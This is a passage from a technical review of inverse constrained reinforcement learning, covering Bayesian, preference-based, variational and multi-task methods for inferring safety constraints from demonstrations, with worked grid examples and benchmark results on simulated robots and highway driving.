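The product has one factor per choice, so the choices need not come from one complete run. For example, a traffic camera at a single junction records the direction each car takes but not its origin or destination. Its recordings still supply usable pairs if all the drivers share a known goal. The maximum-entropy formula for whole trajectories can't use such data directly, because it sums the reward over a complete run. Missing data don't bias the result as long as the gaps are unrelated to the choices. If people switch off their recorders before breaking a rule, the remaining pairs will make the rule look stricter than it is.

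With the same likelihood, a slip into a forbidden cell after a cautious move is not evidence against the constraint, as in McPherson and colleagues' search. But BICRL also keeps the luck term that their search leaves out, so a few unusually lucky or unlucky demonstrations don't make it rank the candidates incorrectly.

Liu and colleagues describe BICRL as running repeatedly, with the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is sound only if each run uses new demonstrations. Applying Bayes' rule five times to the same detour would give a posterior probability of 99.98%, even though that detour is the only evidence.

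### Why the penalty is uncertain too

BICRL samples the penalty together with the constraint set, because we don't know in advance how much reward demonstrators would give up to avoid a forbidden state. The fork example shows what we can learn about the penalty from different recordings.

| Penalty on the shortcut | Chance of one detour | Chance of five detours | Chance of five detours, then one shortcut |
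|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 11.9% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 53.0% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | about 0 |

Five detours rule out a small penalty but can't distinguish 10 from 100, since almost everyone avoids the shortcut in both cases. Above about 10, the posterior for the penalty has the same shape as the prior.

The last column shows why a variable penalty helps with imperfect demonstrators. Suppose a sixth walker takes the shortcut. The greedy search then drops the ban from its list of candidates. With the penalty fixed at 10 and a 10% prior, the probability that the shortcut is forbidden falls from 99.98% to 64%. With a penalty of 4 it is still 99.7%, because occasional lapses are normal when the penalty is moderate. A sampler that can vary the penalty will spend most of its time near values that explain both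 the detours and the lapse.

The penalty has to be finite for this to work. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write it as λ times the logarithm of a 0-or-1 indicator, which is minus infinity for a forbidden pair whenever λ is positive. Taken literally, that formula is a hard ban, which conflicts with BICRL's stated ability to learn from suboptimal demonstrations.

BICRL also uses one penalty for the whole set. If people sometimes cross a lawn they are supposed to avoid but never walk onto a railway line, a single penalty will be too high for the lawn or too low for the railway.

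### The prior decides what happens to unvisited cells

According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL starts from an uninformative prior. If that means that every constraint set is equally likely, each state starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden. Anwar and colleagues point out that the greedy search assumes the same uniform prior. Under a uniform prior, the most probable set, called the maximum a posteriori estimate, is also the set with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian method that returned only this set would therefore over-constrain just as an unrestricted maximum-likelihood search does.

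The posterior mean is more useful. For each state, it gives the total probability of the constraint sets that contain that state. In the earlier example with four routes, once the two better routes are closed, five demonstrations raise the probability of a constraint on the poor route's cell, worth −8, from 50% to 50.8%, and a hundred raise it to 66%. A probability close to the prior means that the demonstrations contain little information about the cell. Neither the greedy search nor a neural φ indicates how much the demonstrations reveal about a cell.

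A prior that expects few constraints also fixes two faults of the greedy stopping rule. If each cell has a 10% chance of being forbidden, a cell joins the most probable set only if banning it makes the demonstrations at least nine times as likely. A cell that 20% of unconstrained trajectories would cross reaches that threshold after ten demonstrations that avoid it, so five no longer produce a false ban. In the example with twenty equally good routes, where the greedy search stopped too soon, each ban makes a hundred demonstrations of the same route about 170 times as likely, well above the threshold.

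### Sampling the sets

A 9-by-9 grid has 2^81 possible sets of forbidden cells, or about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to apply Bayes' rule to each. BICRL approximates the sum over all of them with Markov-chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each set in proportion to its posterior probability. After enough steps, the fraction of steps in which a cell is forbidden approximates the posterior probability that the cell is forbidden.

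Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, set out one step of such a walk for a later method. With the planning that BICRL requires, the step runs as follows:

1. Pick one possible constraint at random and switch it on or off. At regular intervals, change the penalty by a small random amount instead.
2. Solve the planning problem under the changed constraint to get new values of Q and V.
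3. Compute the likelihood of the recordings from these values.
4. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, keep the change. Otherwise, keep it with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, and undo it if it fails.

With a uniform prior, the last step depends only on the likelihood. In the fork example, after five detours, a walk whose current constraint set allows the shortcut always accepts a proposal to forbid it. Once the shortcut is forbidden, the walk accepts a proposal to allow it again about once in 41,000 attempts.

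Because the walk can undo a ban, an early mistake need not last. In the example with two gates and a crossing, the greedy search never withdrew its unnecessary ban on the crossing. With ten demonstrations and penalties large enough to act as bans, the walk settles on sets that contain both gates, and it adds and removes the crossing freely because the likelihood is the same either way. The estimated probability of being forbidden would be close to 100% for each gate and 50% for the crossing, which accurately reflects the evidence in the demonstrations.

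Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. These gains come mainly from discrete state spaces, where planning is exact and each of a finite list of states can be marked as forbidden or allowed.

### Asking for another demonstration

A posterior distribution can guide the choice of the next demonstration, which Papadimitriou and colleagues name as one of its main advantages. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cell that demonstration should pass near. At the fork after one detour, the shortcut has a 48% chance of being forbidden. The cell on the poor route has a 50% chance before anyone has walked, so it is slightly more uncertain.

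Expected information gain measures how much a new demonstration would reduce the uncertainty on average. At the fork it is about 0.72 bits out of a possible 1. Another walker on the usual task would provide only about 0.003 bits about the poor route's cell, because almost nobody would go there even if it were allowed. To learn about that cell, a designer has to set a task in which it lies on the best route.

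The distribution also allows an agent to act cautiously while it is still uncertain about the constraints. One way is to give each state its average penalty under the distribution. With a 48% probability that the shortcut is forbidden, its average penalty is 4.8, so the shortcut is worth 5.2 and the agent takes the detour. With only the 10% prior, the shortcut would be worth 9 and the agent would take it. A single demonstration therefore changes the agent's behaviour even though the probability of the constraint is still slightly below one half. A designer who can't accept occasional disasters would give the worst plausible constraints more weight than this average does.

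### The cost of planning at every step

The second step of the walk takes the most computation. On a small grid, dynamic programming solves the planning problem quickly enough to repeat thousands of times. For a simulated robot, planning means training a neural policy. If that took an hour, a walk of 10,000 steps would take more than a year, most of it spent on proposals that are then rejected.

Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce the computation with a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them into an estimate for the whole. Dividing a 9-by-9 grid into nine blocks of nine cells leaves 512 possible sets per block, or 4,608 in all, instead of 2^81. Planning within a block also takes less computation. The likelihood allows this division because a run that crosses several blocks can be cut into fragments that are still valid evidence.

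The difficulty is at the borders between blocks. A demonstrator may turn left in one block to avoid an obstacle two blocks ahead, and inference confined to the first block could mark a harmless cell next to the turn as forbidden. Solving each local problem requires good estimates of the value of leaving the block at each exit, and those values depend on constraints elsewhere.

Splitting the domain still leaves a list of states for the sampler to switch on and off. A continuous space has no such list, and Liu and colleagues describe extending BICRL to continuous domains as an open problem. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the posterior over constraints has no closed form, so later methods approximate it with a simpler family of distributions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies MCMC to unknown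 rewards in continuous environments, argues that samples can follow a posterior of any shape, given enough computation, whereas an approximation is limited to the shapes its designer has chosen. The computation is heavy, but it happens during learning, and the trained agent then needs less than a millisecond per step.

### Ranked groups of demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown keep the random walk and remove the planning. BICRL has to plan because its likelihood compares each recorded choice with all the alternatives the demonstrator passed up. Their preference-based method, PBICRL, compares recordings only with each other. A person sorts the recordings into groups, from best to worst, and for a recording τᵢ from a better group than τⱼ the model assumes

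P(τᵢ preferred to τⱼ) = exp(β · r̄(τᵢ) − m) / [exp(β · r̄(τᵢ) − m) + exp(β · r̄(τⱼ))].

Here r̄ is the average reward per step, including the candidate penalties, and m is a margin that the designer sets. Scoring a proposal means adding up penalties along existing trajectories, so no policy is needed. Sorting also takes little effort, since 180 judgements give 10,800 comparisons when each of the three groups has 60 recordings.

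The walk now works with features of the state, such as "inside the red region", instead of switching individual cells. Each feature has a yes-or-no indicator and its own penalty, so PBICRL can learn that one violation is worse than another, which isn't possible with a single shared penalty.

The formula includes a margin because rankings, like that of the five detours at the fork, give little information about the size of a penalty. With m = 0 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two recordings differ by 3 in average reward and β is 1, this model gives the better one a 95% chance of being preferred, and a larger penalty can add only 5 points. With a margin of 2.9 the chance drops to 52%, so a larger gap can raise it much more, which pushes the sampler to widen the gap. Papadimitriou and Brown ask the expert roughly how the gaps between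 groups compare, run the inference with several sets of margins, and keep the set that reproduces the stated ratio. The information about severity comes from this extra judgement by the expert, and each set of margins requires another run of the sampler.

In Papadimitriou and Brown's first test, a point moves to a goal past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. Without margins, PBICRL correctly identified the two constrained features among four, while a version without the yes-or-no indicators also penalized the two harmless features. PBICRL's estimates improved significantly once they tuned the margins to a stated ratio of about four to one. They repeated the test with a simulated robot arm that must reach a target near two forbidden boxes.

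The harder tests use HalfCheetah and Ant with a forbidden zone that starts at position 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. PBICRL had to infer both the starting position and the penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown compared it with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues, which received 200 good demonstrations, some of which entered the zone. The table gives the mean squared error of the inferred position over five runs.

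| Method | Demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | 200 good | 69.74 | 103.37 |
| PBICRL | 20 good, 20 bad | 50.68 | 0.78 |
| PBICRL | 50 good, 50 bad | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| PBICRL | 100 good, 100 bad | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| PBICRL | 200 good, 200 bad | 0.017 | 0.011 |

An error of 69.74 corresponds to a distance of about 8.4, and 103.37 to about 10.2, so the older method placed both boundaries close to where the robots start. PBICRL with 100 demonstrations per group missed the boundaries by less than half a unit. It took 53 to 55 minutes, compared with about six hours for the older method, which makes it six to seven times faster, somewhat less than the order of magnitude Papadimitriou and Brown cite.

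The comparison favours PBICRL, because it had a hundred examples of the violation and its rival had none labelled as bad. When one group of demonstrations enters the forbidden zone and the other doesn't, finding the boundary is nearly the same as finding the position that separates the two groups. The result with 20 demonstrations per group suggests that small samples can make the method unreliable. On HalfCheetah the standard deviation, 98.68, was almost twice the mean, as we would see if four runs found the boundary and the fifth missed it by about 16 units.

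Averaging the reward over the length of a run also introduces a bias, because the same violation counts for less in a longer run. One violation with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 2 in a run of 50 steps but by only 0.2 in a run of 500. With β = 1 and everything else equal, the model would assign a probability of 88% to a clean run being preferred to the violating one in the first case and 55% in the second.

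PBICRL's main drawback is that it needs ranked groups of demonstrations. BICRL and the greedy search need only demonstrations of good behavior, but PBICRL also needs demonstrations of bad behavior, preferably in several degrees. A simulator can supply these easily, as it did in all four of Papadimitriou and Brown's environments. For a surgical robot or a car among pedestrians, the bad group would have to come from a simulator, accident records or near misses. Someone must also specify the relevant features, or at least the form of the boundary, and Papadimitriou and Brown leave learning features in higher-dimensional environments to future work.

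## A variational method tested on robots and highway driving

BICRL finds a posterior distribution over constraints with a random walk, which needs a finite list of states and a new plan at every step. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). This method replaces the walk with an approximation of the posterior that a neural network can learn, so the Bayesian approach can work for robots and cars. The paper also introduces a common benchmark, because earlier researchers had each tested their methods on their own tasks.

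### Turning Bayes' rule into an optimisation

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the evidence, p(D), the probability of the recordings averaged over every possible constraint. In a continuous space this average covers infinitely many functions φ, and nobody can compute it exactly. Variational inference avoids computing it by searching a family of simple distributions q for the one closest to the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence.

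The posterior is unknown, so the distance to it is unknown too. An identity makes the search possible anyway:

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q, posterior), where

ELBO(q) = (average of log P(D|φ) over draws of φ from q) − KL(q, prior).

The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The ELBO's first term favours constraints under which the recordings are likely, and its second term penalises q for moving away from the prior.

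The fork from the last example shows how the two terms trade off. The shortcut is worth 10 and the detour 8, the shortcut has a 10% prior probability of being forbidden, and one walker has taken the detour. Here q is a single number, the probability that the shortcut is forbidden.

| q | Average log-likelihood | Distance from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.914 | 0 | −1.914 |
| 48% | −1.101 | 0.473 | −1.574 |
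| 90% | −0.213 | 1.758 | −1.971 |

The ELBO is highest at q = 48%, the same answer Bayes' rule gave directly. There it equals the logarithm of 20.7%, the evidence. A q of 10% doesn't account for the detour, and a q of 90% is further from the prior than one detour justifies.

In this example q can match the posterior exactly, but in larger problems it usually can't. VICRL gives φ a separate distribution at each state-action pair, so q can't represent dependence between pairs. Suppose every demonstrator avoids a corridor of two cells, either of which may be forbidden. Under the true posterior, at least one cell is certainly forbidden, but it is uncertain which. If q gives each cell a 50% chance of being forbidden independently, it leaves a 25% chance that both are open, which is inconsistent with the recordings. The closest q makes one cell certainly forbidden and leaves the other at its prior.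 BICRL's random walk avoids this problem by sampling whole sets of cells.

### A Beta distribution at each state-action pair

Neural ICRL's network returns one number, φ(s,a), while VICRL's returns two positive numbers, u and v, which define a Beta distribution for φ(s,a). This distribution covers the values between 0 and 1, has mean u/(u + v), and becomes narrower as u + v grows.

Beta(1,9) and Beta(10,90) both have a mean of 0.1, so neural ICRL would return the same φ for both. Their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. A draw of φ exceeds 0.3 about 4% of the time with Beta(1,9) and practically never with Beta(10,90). *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggests reading u − 1 as the number of examples in which the behaviour was feasible and v − 1 as the number in which it was not. Then Beta(1,9) stands for eight examples, all infeasible, and Beta(10,90) for nine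 feasible and 89 infeasible ones. Both suggest a prohibition, but Beta(10,90) is based on far more evidence.

The training objective is the ELBO, with neural ICRL's likelihood in the first term. The second term has a closed formula because the prior is also a Beta distribution. For a prior Beta(u₀, v₀), the divergence at one pair is

log[Γ(u+v) / Γ(u₀+v₀)] + log[Γ(u₀)Γ(v₀) / (Γ(u)Γ(v))] + (u − u₀)·[d(u) − d(u+v)] + (v − v₀)·[d(v) − d(u+v)].

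Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and d is the derivative of its logarithm. With the uniform prior Beta(1,1), the divergence is 1.31 for Beta(1,9) and 2.12 for Beta(10,90), so a narrow distribution must fit the recordings better to offset its larger divergence.

Under the uniform prior, Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 0.9, also receives a penalty of 1.31, so the prior does not favour permission. A designer who wants to discourage unnecessary bans can instead choose Beta(9,1) as the prior, which reduces its penalty to zero and raises the penalty for Beta(1,9) to 21.7. The prior then plays the same role as neural ICRL's regulariser, which penalises low feasibility. Liu and colleagues point out that their version also controls how spread out the distribution is.

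VICRL simplifies the second term by summing the divergence over the recorded state-action pairs. This makes training in small batches easy, but it weakens the Bayesian interpretation. In exact Bayesian inference, the likelihood term grows with every new recording while the divergence from the prior counts only once, so a large data set overrides the prior. Here both terms grow together. A hundred identical recordings therefore give the same balance between them as one recording does, and the spread of the Beta distribution need not shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

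### Why sampling makes the agent more cautious

In the policy step, each action has a cost of 1 − φ, where φ is drawn from the distribution for that state-action pair. If an agent takes 100 steps through pairs with the distribution Beta(9,1), there is an 18% chance that at least one draw falls below 0.5. With Beta(90,10), which has the same mean of 0.9, the chance is practically zero. Liu and colleagues explain that VICRL looks for a policy that satisfies the constraint in all its trajectories, not only on average. Such a policy has to avoid pairs where low draws are plausible, even if their mean feasibility is high.

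But sampling in the policy step can't be the whole explanation. The cost 1 − φ is linear in φ, so its average equals the cost at the mean, and the Lagrange multiplier responds to average costs. The draws have a clearer effect in the constraint step, which uses log φ. The average of log φ is −2.83 for Beta(1,9) and −2.35 for Beta(10,90), which both have mean 0.1, compared with −2.30 if φ is exactly 0.1. Where the agent goes more often than the demonstrators, training can therefore lower the average of log φ by either reducing the mean or widening the distribution. Where the demonstrators go more often, training pushes toward a high mean and a narrow distribution.

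VICRL keeps neural ICRL's product of φ over a trajectory, so it also depends on trajectory length. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, which uses VICRL as a baseline, identifies the opposite danger, that a trajectory with a very high reward can look promising even though φ is only about 0.5 at some of its steps. With β = 1, a route that earns 5 more than the demonstrated one and has a single step at φ = 0.5 still gets 74 times the demonstrated route's weight. Maximizing the likelihood will lower that φ if the agent takes the route often enough in training, but until then the agent has a strong incentive to take it.

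### Five robots with a position limit

Checking an inferred constraint requires knowing the true one, so Liu and colleagues imposed known limits on five simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Ant keep Anwar and colleagues' ban on positions behind x = −3. Walker, which also moves backwards more easily, has the same ban. Swimmer moves forwards more easily and may not go beyond x = 0.5. The fifth robot is a cart that balances a pole and gets more reward on the left, where part of the track is off limits.

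For each task they trained an agent that knew the true limit and recorded its runs, keeping only those without a violation. VICRL, neural ICRL (which the benchmark calls MECL), a binary classifier and GAIL-Constraint then learned from these recordings. The last two are similar to the baselines in the original neural ICRL experiments. The table gives each method's feasible reward, which is the reward an agent collects before it first breaks the true limit, followed by its violation rate, which is the share of runs in which it breaks the limit.

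| Task | Neural ICRL | VICRL | GAIL-Constraint | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% |
| Ant | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% |
| Pendulum | 1.0; 73% | 6.6; 39% | 0.9; 100% | 5.7; 58% |
| Walker | 127; 19% | 93; 7% | 28; 0% | 49; 0% |
| Swimmer | 64; 88% | 191; 59% | 578; 42% | 142; 84% |

VICRL earned the highest reward on HalfCheetah, Ant and the pendulum. Its clearest advantage over neural ICRL was on HalfCheetah, where its violation rate was 0%, compared with 40% for neural ICRL. On Swimmer it reduced violations from 88% to 59%, which is still poor, and GAIL-Constraint had both higher reward and fewer violations. On Walker, neural ICRL earned about a third more reward than VICRL but broke the limit more often.

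Comparing the pendulum scores only with each other makes them look better than they are. The cart earns 0.1 per step at or to the right of the centre and 1 per step slightly to the left, between −0.015 and −0.01. A run lasts up to 100 steps, so an agent that balanced on the right throughout would earn 10 without any risk, while VICRL earned 6.6.

The results also vary a great deal between training runs. VICRL's standard deviation on Walker was 94, as large as its mean. Liu and colleagues ran significance tests, but they compared test runs of agents from one training seed at a time and then averaged the p-values over five seeds. On Walker, the p-value was 0.03 for neural ICRL's higher reward and 0.10 for VICRL's lower violation rate. These p-values are evidence that particular trained agents behave differently, but weaker evidence that the methods would rank in the same order if both were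 retrained.

Neural ICRL did much worse on HalfCheetah in this benchmark than in Anwar and colleagues' own experiments, where it matched the demonstrator. One possible reason is that the benchmark gave all the methods networks with three layers of 64 units, whereas Anwar and colleagues had used a much smaller constraint network for this robot. Using the same settings for every method makes the comparison more even, but the settings may suit some methods better than others. The robot tasks have since become a standard test, and later researchers have rerun them to test whether a learned penalty does as well as a learned constraint.

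### Driving on German motorways

The second group of tasks uses HighD, the German traffic recordings that Baert and colleagues also used to test their method. The benchmark picks a recorded scene at random and gives the agent control of one car, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The agent must reach its destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. It observes 76 features and controls two quantities. One version of the task forbids speeds above 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other forbids coming within 20 metres of another car.

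| Limit | Neural ICRL | VICRL | GAIL-Constraint | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% | −19.1; 14% | −0.3; 33% |
| Distance | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% | −17.0; 19% | 3.8; 33% |

Under the distance limit, VICRL broke the rule in 31% of runs, compared with 41% for neural ICRL, and earned slightly more. Under the speed limit, VICRL broke the rule less often than neural ICRL but earned slightly less. The reward gaps between the three methods with rewards near zero are small compared with the standard deviations of those rewards, which are between 10 and 12. An earlier version of the paper, which averaged 30 test runs instead of 50, reported the opposite order of rewards under the speed limit, with 10.0 for VICRL and 7.0 for neural ICRL. It also reported a reward of 26.3 for VICRL under the distance limit, compared with 4.6 in the final table.

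GAIL-Constraint had the fewest violations and by far the lowest rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rewards to its agents leaving the road much more often than those trained with the other methods. This may also help explain the low violation rate, since a car that soon leaves the road has less time to exceed a speed limit. The violation rate alone is therefore not a good measure of safety. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, especially under the distance limit.

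Liu and colleagues set the limits themselves instead of deriving them from the recorded drivers. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster than that at the start. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres. The larger gap matches the usual advice to leave two seconds between cars at 30 m/s, but agents that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep gaps this large. The final minimum gap is 20 metres, only two thirds of a second at that speed. The benchmark thus tests whether a method can recover limits chosen to be achievable, in otherwise realistic traffic.

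### Inferred constraints that are too large

Liu and colleagues also ran the four methods on a 7-by-7 grid with four arrangements of forbidden cells, so that they could examine the inferred constraints directly as well as the agents' scores. Most of the methods learned policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but in most settings the inferred constraint was significantly larger than the true one. VICRL and neural ICRL both include a term meant to keep the constraint small, and Liu and colleagues conclude that its effect was limited.

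Inferring a distribution over φ does not remove this over-constraining, because the likelihood still causes it. The prior can counteract it, but how strongly depends on the prior the designer chooses.

### Violating demonstrations, noise and two limits

The trained demonstrator sometimes broke the limit, and the benchmark can keep those runs in the data. Liu and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with data sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share grew, the agents broke the limit more often and earned less feasible reward.

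The two-bridge example, with routes worth 10, 9 and 7, shows why the likelihood leads to this result. If φ is 1 on the upper bridge and 20% of demonstrators cross the forbidden lower one, the best fit sets φ to 0.10 on the lower bridge. If 50% cross it, the best fit sets φ to 0.42. An unconstrained agent would cross the lower bridge 70.5% of the time, so when 80% of demonstrators cross it, the best fit leaves it fully open and lowers φ on the safe bridge to 0.60. A Beta distribution cannot correct this, because it represents uncertainty about φ and not the possibility that some demonstrators broke the rule.

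The noise experiments added a random amount to the robot's next state at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with a scale of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods performed well at the two smaller scales and worse at the largest. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations for neural ICRL and the classifier, which Liu and colleagues attribute to stricter learned constraints. The same amount of noise is harder to handle in some tasks than in others. On the pendulum, the best permitted strip of track is only 0.005 wide, so noise of 0.01 can carry the cart across the boundary in one step, whereas a HalfCheetah running forwards from the origin is three units away from its limit.

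In the last of these tests, the driving agent had to obey the speed limit and the distance limit together. A single φ can represent both, since it only has to fall when either limit is broken. The agents earned much less reward than with one limit, although their violation rates changed little. A low φ did not show which rule caused it, and a designer who wanted to relax one limit would have to train again.

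### A confidence level chosen by the user

VICRL produces a distribution but does not specify how cautiously an agent should use it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and sets a trajectory's feasibility to the value that a sample from its Beta distribution exceeds with that probability. The learned constraint should then be at least as strict as the true one with the chosen confidence, and it should loosen as more demonstrations narrow the distribution.

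In the paper's tests on Walker, agents broke the limit less often and collected less reward as the confidence level rose from 30% to 90%. Another test measured whether feasibility estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the trajectories to which a model gives an 80% chance of being feasible are feasible. On 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible, the new method was better calibrated than VICRL on four of the five robots and about equal on the pendulum. The new method is slower than VICRL and unsuitable for very large sets of demonstrations because it compares each of the agent's trajectories with every demonstration.

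### Trained demonstrators and simple thresholds

All the demonstrations in the benchmark come from trained agents, including those on the highway, where the recorded human drivers appear only as surrounding traffic. Liu and colleagues used agents because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so they could not have checked constraints inferred from human driving. This leaves open whether the method can infer people's rules from their behaviour.

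The trained agents are not ideal demonstrators either. On some of the easier tasks, agents that had inferred the constraint did better than the demonstrator, which knew the true limit. The demonstrator was therefore giving up reward for reasons unrelated to the constraint, and an ICRL method can wrongly infer a ban from such a loss. Keeping only runs without violations also distorts the data when outcomes are random. If an action ends in a violation 5% of the time, the recordings will contain only the other 95% and the action will look safe.

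The true constraints are also simple. Each is a threshold on one quantity, such as position, speed or distance, although the network has to work out which of up to 113 observed features matters. Liu and colleagues leave nonlinear constraints and inputs such as camera images to future work. Their later survey lists ten robot tasks, with new limits on leg speed, running speed and thigh angle, but each is still a threshold on one quantity. A method could score well on all ten tasks without being able to learn a rule that depends on several quantities at once, such as "leave more room in the rain when the car ahead is braking".

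## One constraint learned from several tasks

On the small grid in the VICRL benchmark, most of the inferred constraints were larger than the true ones, even though the training objective discouraged unnecessary bans. Demonstrations of other tasks can show that some of these bans are wrong. A person making toast and a person washing up have different goals, but neither breaks the plates. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks, each with its own known reward, to learn the one constraint that all the demonstrators share. Chou and colleagues posed this problem in 2018 and solved it with an integer program over a grid of cells, whereas Kim and colleagues need only a simulator and standard reinforcement learning.

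### A second task on a small grid

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right on a grid with three columns and four rows. Cell b2 is forbidden. The first task is to get from a2 to c2 as quickly as possible, and its demonstrator detours through row 1. The second task is to get from a3 to c3, and its demonstrator walks straight along row 3.

| Row | Column a | Column b | Column c |
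|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| 3 | task 2 | task 2 | task 2 |
| 2 | task 1 | forbidden | task 1 |
| 1 | task 1 | task 1 | task 1 |

With the first demonstration alone, the most likely constraint bans all seven cells that the demonstrator did not enter, six of which are harmless. An agent that obeys it can't start the second task. The second demonstration shows that row 3 is safe, so the largest ban consistent with both demonstrations covers only b2 and row 4. Row 4 stays banned until a demonstrator passes through it in some task.

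The benefit of learning from several tasks depends on which tasks people happen to demonstrate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. Its tests include a simulated quadcopter with 12 state dimensions and a real robot arm with seven joints.

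Another option is to accept the large ban. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent use only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. The method works without knowledge of the demonstrators' reward, but Kim and colleagues object that the agent can only replay what it has seen and may do very badly on a new task.

### One cost function, several policies

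Kim and colleagues set up the learning problem as a game. One player chooses a cost function c, and the other chooses a policy π_k for each task k. With π_E,k for the demonstrator of task k and J_k for the expected reward in that task, the game is

max over c, min over all π_k, max over all λ_k ≥ 0, of the sum over k of [J_k(π_E,k) − J_k(π_k) + λ_k · (J^c(π_k) − J^c(π_E,k))].

Training pushes the policies to earn more reward than the demonstrators without incurring a higher cost. It also adjusts the cost function c to make the policies' cost as high as possible relative to the demonstrators'. Each task has its own multiplier λ_k, but all tasks share c. With a single task, the multiplier and c could be merged into one learned penalty.

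The algorithm alternates between the players. For each task, it trains a policy that maximises the reward while keeping its total cost within a limit. It then picks the cost function that maximises the separation between the demonstrators and all the policies trained so far, minus a regularising term that limits how much the cost function changes between rounds.

In the small grid, every direct run crosses column b once. Suppose the agents and demonstrators cross it as follows before any constraint is in place.

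| Cell | Task 1 agent | Task 1 demonstrator | Task 2 agent | Task 2 demonstrator | Agents minus demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b4 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% | +11 points |
| b3 | 14% | 0% | 80% | 100% | −6 points |
| b2 | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0% | +80 points |
| b1 | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −85 points |

A cost on b2 separates the agents from the demonstrators best. A cost on b3 also helps if we count only the first task, where the agent visits b3 in 14% of runs and the demonstrator never does, but it hurts once we include the second task. A cost on b4 helps with both tasks, so the game still closes row 4.

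However, the margin for b3 is small. Once the agent in the second task takes row 3 every time, as its demonstrator does, the difference becomes +14 points. The multi-task algorithm therefore considers only cost functions that give every demonstrator an expected total cost of at most zero. If costs can't be negative, this rules out any cost on b3.

### What the guarantee covers

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that in at least one round of the game the trained policy π satisfies

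J^{c\*}(π) − J^{c\*}(π_E) ≤ ε̄ · T and J(π) ≥ J(π_E),

where c\* is the true constraint, T is the number of steps in a run and ε̄ is the average regret. Regret measures how far the chosen cost functions fell short of the best single cost function in hindsight, and with a suitable update rule its average shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The proof has two parts, one for reward and one for safety. The demonstrator always meets the limit that the learned cost function sets, so an agent that maximises reward within that limit gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator. For safety, c\* is one of the candidate cost functions, so the best candidate in hindsight separates the agents from the demonstrator at least as well as c\* does. In each round, the agent's cost is also no higher than the demonstrator's under the cost function it was trained with. If the agents repeatedly broke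 the true constraint by a wide margin, c\* would have been a much better choice than the cost functions actually chosen, and the regret would be large.

The guarantee doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, but it does require that the true constraint is among the candidates and that policy training always finds the best policy. It also covers only the agent's behaviour on that task, so a cost function that bans row 4 for no reason still satisfies it.

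For new tasks, Kim and colleagues first give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly, up to its scale. There must be as many different optimal demonstrators as state-action pairs, and each must give up reward because of the constraint. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves would need 648 demonstrators. Even that many may not be enough, because a cost that is added when an agent enters a cell and subtracted when it leaves adds nothing to the total for any run from start to goal, so no demonstration can reveal it.

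Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from some distribution. With enough tasks, agents trained with the learned constraint are, on average over new tasks, nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and an allowed error of a tenth of the run's length, the inequality in their proof requires about 2,100 tasks. The safety bound still allows an average excess cost of three tenths of the run's length, where each step can cost at most 1. Because the bound applies only to the average, an agent could be very unsafe on a few rare tasks and still satisfy it.

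### Ants and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task game on the Ant robot with two known limits, a speed limit of 0.75 and a diagonal line that the robot may not cross. They made the learned constraint a linear function of only the robot's speed or position so that they could compare it with the true limit. As a baseline, they adapted the method of Chou and colleagues, which fits the constraint once to behaviour that earns more reward than the demonstrator. The table gives averages over three training runs.

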